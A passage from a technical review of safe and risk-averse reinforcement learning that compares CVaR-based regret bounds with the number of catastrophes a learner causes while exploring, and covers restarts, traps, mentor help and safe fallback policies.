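episodes, when the regret is 20,000 (own calculation). This leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues give explicit constants for a slot-machine problem. With 100 actions, their lower bound rules out an average gap of 0.1 in fewer than about 50 rounds, and their upper bound guarantees it only after about 3.3 billion (own calculation, for a failure probability of 5%).

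Suppose a catastrophe gives a return of 0, every other episode gives 1, and the best policy never causes a catastrophe. Two very different learners can both have a regret of 20,000 after 200,000 episodes (own calculation):

- One always plays a policy with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Its static loss is 0.1 per episode, and it causes about 1,000 catastrophes.
- The other spends its first 20,000 episodes on a policy that is certain to end in catastrophe, and then plays the best policy. It causes 20,000 catastrophes.

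Static CVaR does not change as the probability of failure rises above α, so a policy that fails 5% of the time adds as much regret as one that always fails.

In this all-or-nothing case, the expected number of catastrophes always lies between α times the regret and the regret itself (own derivation), and the two learners are the extremes of that range. A regret bound therefore limits the total harm. Because the bound grows like √K, the share of episodes that end in catastrophe shrinks toward zero, but the total number of catastrophes can keep rising.

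Regret also leaves out any harm that the best policy would cause. If the best policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe in each episode, a learner that follows it from the start has no regret but still causes about 2,000 catastrophes in 200,000 episodes.

Wang and colleagues' claim is therefore roughly right if safe exploration means low cumulative harm in the long run, but wrong if it means that every episode has to be safe, because any single policy can be as dangerous as possible without violating a regret bound.

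### Trying an action because it is uncertain

Optimistic exploration adds to the early harm by leading the learner to try some actions because it has little data on them. For example, Bernstein-UCB, a bandit algorithm by Wang and colleagues, ranks each action by its estimated CVaR plus a bonus for uncertainty, and its regret is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose the algorithm chooses between two actions for 200,000 rounds at α = 0.05. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other always ends in catastrophe and gives 0. With the published bonus and a failure probability of 5%, the algorithm chooses the catastrophic action about 1,100 times (own calculation), because the bonus starts out large enough to outweigh the action's record of catastrophes.

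Replacing negative shortfall estimates with zero, as CVaR-UCBVI does, would reduce the number to about 22. The regret theorem's bound doesn't reflect this improvement, because at this size it is above 200,000, the most regret any learner could have (own calculation).

Keramati and colleagues make the learner optimistic by moving probability from the worst observed outcomes to the best possible one. After n tries of an action, they move c/√n, where c is a constant. With c = 1, an action that fails 10% of the time would appear never to fail until the learner had tried it about 100 times and seen about ten failures (own calculation).

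### Counting the bad outcomes

Suppose a learner with the iterated objective at α = 0.05 must distinguish an action that fails with probability 0.05 from one that fails with probability 0.04. By the rule used for the chain of rare transitions, this takes about 0.05/0.01² = 500 visits, during which the worse action fails about 25 times.

A more careful calculation gives higher numbers. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a sequential test that discards an action once its record fits the higher failure rate much better than the lower one. With a 5% chance of wrongly discarding the better action, such a test would need about 2,500 tries to discard the worse action, including about 124 failures (own calculation).

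The number of failures needed doesn't depend on how rarely the learner reaches the state. A rarer state spreads the same 25 failures over more episodes. Suppose the state lies behind three transitions of probability 0.1, so the learner reaches it once in 1,000 episodes, and a failure there is the only possible loss. The 500 visits then take about 500,000 episodes. If the learner plays the worse action throughout, the totals are as follows (own calculation):

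| Measure | Total over 500,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Iterated regret | 100,000 |
| Static regret | 100 |
| Failures | 25 |
| Failures the better action would have avoided | 5 |

In this example, multiplying the static regret by α gives the 5 avoidable failures. The iterated regret can't be converted into a number of failures this way, because it grows by 0.2 in every episode, including the 999 in 1,000 that never reach the state.

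Under the worst-path objective, a learner needs only one failure to identify a dangerous action, but it has to experience that failure. In the earlier MaxWP example, where regret was about 60,000, harm was possible in about 1,000 episodes and occurred in one.

Castellano and colleagues measure exposure during learning, which is the number of rounds in which the learner tries an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. When no damage is acceptable, their algorithm discards an action the first time it causes damage, so it tries an action that causes damage with probability p an average of 1/p times. If three unsafe actions cause damage with probabilities 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the algorithm finds all of them after an average exposure of 1,110 rounds and exactly three damaging events (own calculation).

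MaxWP has a similar property. In a state with a safe alternative, the learner never repeats an action after seeing it cause a catastrophe, because it never underestimates the alternative (own derivation). It therefore causes at most one catastrophe per dangerous action in such states, however large the regret.

### Every episode starts afresh

These counts are for a learner that survives its failures. In the episodic model of Du and colleagues, a crashed helicopter is intact again when the next episode starts, so the learner loses at most one episode's return.

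Without restarts, the learner in the previous example could not collect its data. The chance of making 500 visits without failing, at a 5% failure rate per visit, is about one in 140 billion (own calculation). The regret bounds are also uninformative here, because a life without restarts is a single long episode. At K = 1 the term √(SAK/α) is about 45, but the regret can't exceed 1 (own calculation).

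*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of the problem. One action earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as the learner keeps choosing it. The other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, so in at least one of them its regret grows in proportion to time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

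Optimism makes traps more dangerous, because a learner that knows one action gives a reward of 0.9 will try an untried action if it assumes that action may give 1. Some definitions of regret don't count the damage from a trap, because they compare the learner only with what is still achievable after its past mistakes. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

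Limiting how bad a single outcome can be has a similar effect to restarts. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove this limit. In each round, their learner sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They prove that a learner that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Their algorithm follows the policy only in situations close enough to familiar ones.

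Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor for help, such as a surgeon supervising a surgical robot. They assume that what the learner knows about one state carries over to similar states. The learner's average regret relative to the mentor and how often it asks for help then both shrink toward zero, without restarts. But learning can be extremely slow. When n numbers describe a state, the regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, so with n = 10, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps (own calculation).

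### Ways to reduce the harm

If an agent learns in a simulator, its accidents happen in software. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* shows that learning in the real environment can take about as few trials as learning from a simulator, so in that setting the main benefit of a simulator is safety. For iterated CVaR, a simulator also removes the wait for rare states. Kosoy objects that a simulator may not reflect all the details of the physical world, and Plaut and colleagues object that sufficiently general agents will still meet unfamiliar situations after deployment.

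Prior data can provide a cautious starting policy. Wendl and colleagues train one on existing records and penalize it for leaving the situations those records cover. They can also train it in a simulator if they know a limit on how far it departs from reality.

A learner can use a known safe policy as a fallback while it explores. SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes its preferred action and then switches to the safe policy. The learner takes the action if the total is below the permitted cost, and otherwise uses the safe policy. It explores optimistically in its own model of the environment, where an episode ends as soon as the learner would need the fallback.

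With high probability, SOOPER satisfies the constraint in every episode, and its regret is bounded. This is the strongest of these guarantees, but the constraint limits only the expected cost. If a catastrophe costs 1 and the limit is 0.001, the guarantee still allows about 200 catastrophes in 200,000 episodes (own calculation, ignoring discounting). The proof also assumes a starting policy that is safe under every plausible model, and known limits on how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change. Like most such results, it assumes periodic restarts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lists these among the strong assumptions that earlier work needed when the learner had no outside help, along with a policy that satisfies the constraints by some margin.

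**Limits imposed during learning** don't require a known safe policy. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on the average cost of each action. An action counts as safe only if it meets the limit and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. A safe action therefore can't lead the agent into a dangerous state where no action is permitted.

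The learner has to discover which actions are safe, so it may exceed the limit while learning. Zuo and colleagues add up the amounts by which it exceeds the limit, without letting steps below the limit offset steps above it. Their bound on this sum has a leading term of H√(SAK), or about 45,000 for SA = 100 and K = 200,000 episodes of H = 10 steps (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms). If every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the sum grows only like a power of log K.

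*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits violations to an initial phase, when the algorithm is estimating the environment and its policies may be unsafe. With high probability, every later policy is safe. The total violation therefore doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but all of it falls on the people affected during the initial phase.

### CVaR of the regret itself

All the regret bounds so far limit the sum of the gaps from one run of learning. The October 2026 preprint *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* is about how large the regret is in the worst runs. Suppose one learner always has a regret of 100, while another has zero regret in 95% of runs and 2,000 in the other 5%. Both average 100, but at α = 0.05 the CVaR of the regret is 100 for the first and 2,000 for the second (own calculation).

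In this Bayesian setting, the learner plays K episodes in an environment drawn from a prior, a probability distribution over environments. The CVaR is the average regret over the worst share α of outcomes, which vary with the environment, the random transitions and the learner's own random choices. (The preprint uses α for the share left out, so the formulas here are converted.) The regret compares average returns, with rewards of up to 1 per step.

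The preprint bounds the lowest CVaR that any algorithm can achieve under the least favourable prior. The upper bound uses the Bernstein version of UCBVI, which ignores the prior. In every environment, the regret of this algorithm exceeds a known bound B with probability at most δ, so the same holds under any prior. Since regret can't exceed KH,

CVaR of the regret ≤ B + KHδ/α.

Setting δ = α/(KH) reduces the last term to 1. The leading term is then of order H√(SAK) · log(1/α), leaving out other logarithms.

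For the lower bound, the environment has three states. The first action leads to a good or a bad state, where the learner stays for the rest of the episode. One action has a slightly higher chance of reaching the good state, and the learner doesn't know which. For α below 1/4, the CVaR of the regret is then at least

min{ (H − 1)K/8 , (H − 1)/(2√6) · √(AK · log(1/(4α))) }.

With three states, the two bounds grow in the same way with H, A and K, and differ by a factor of about √log(1/α), ignoring other logarithmic factors. The lower bound doesn't capture how the difficulty grows with the number of states. The upper bound also has large constants. For S = 3, A = 4, H = 10 and α = 0.05, it falls below the highest possible regret only after about 3.4 billion episodes (own calculation).

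Caution about unlucky runs increases the regret bound much less than caution about bad episodes. At α = 0.0001, the factor log(1/α) is about 9, compared with 1/√α = 100 in the static lower bound (own calculation). But caution about unlucky runs does not protect against bad episodes, because a policy with the highest average return adds no regret in this setting, even if it crashes once in every thousand episodes. An April 2026 precursor, *Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems*, also distinguishes its criterion from static CVaR regret within one environment and from iterated CVaR.

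The same conversion can cover both kinds of risk (own derivation). The regret bound for CVaR-UCBVI also holds with high probability in every environment, so adding Kδ/α′ to it bounds the CVaR of the static regret at a second level α′, under any prior. The result for ICVaR-RM is weaker because a prior may include environments with an arbitrarily small minimum reach probability. Only the factor 1/√(α^{H−1}), which grows exponentially with episode length, applies to all of them.
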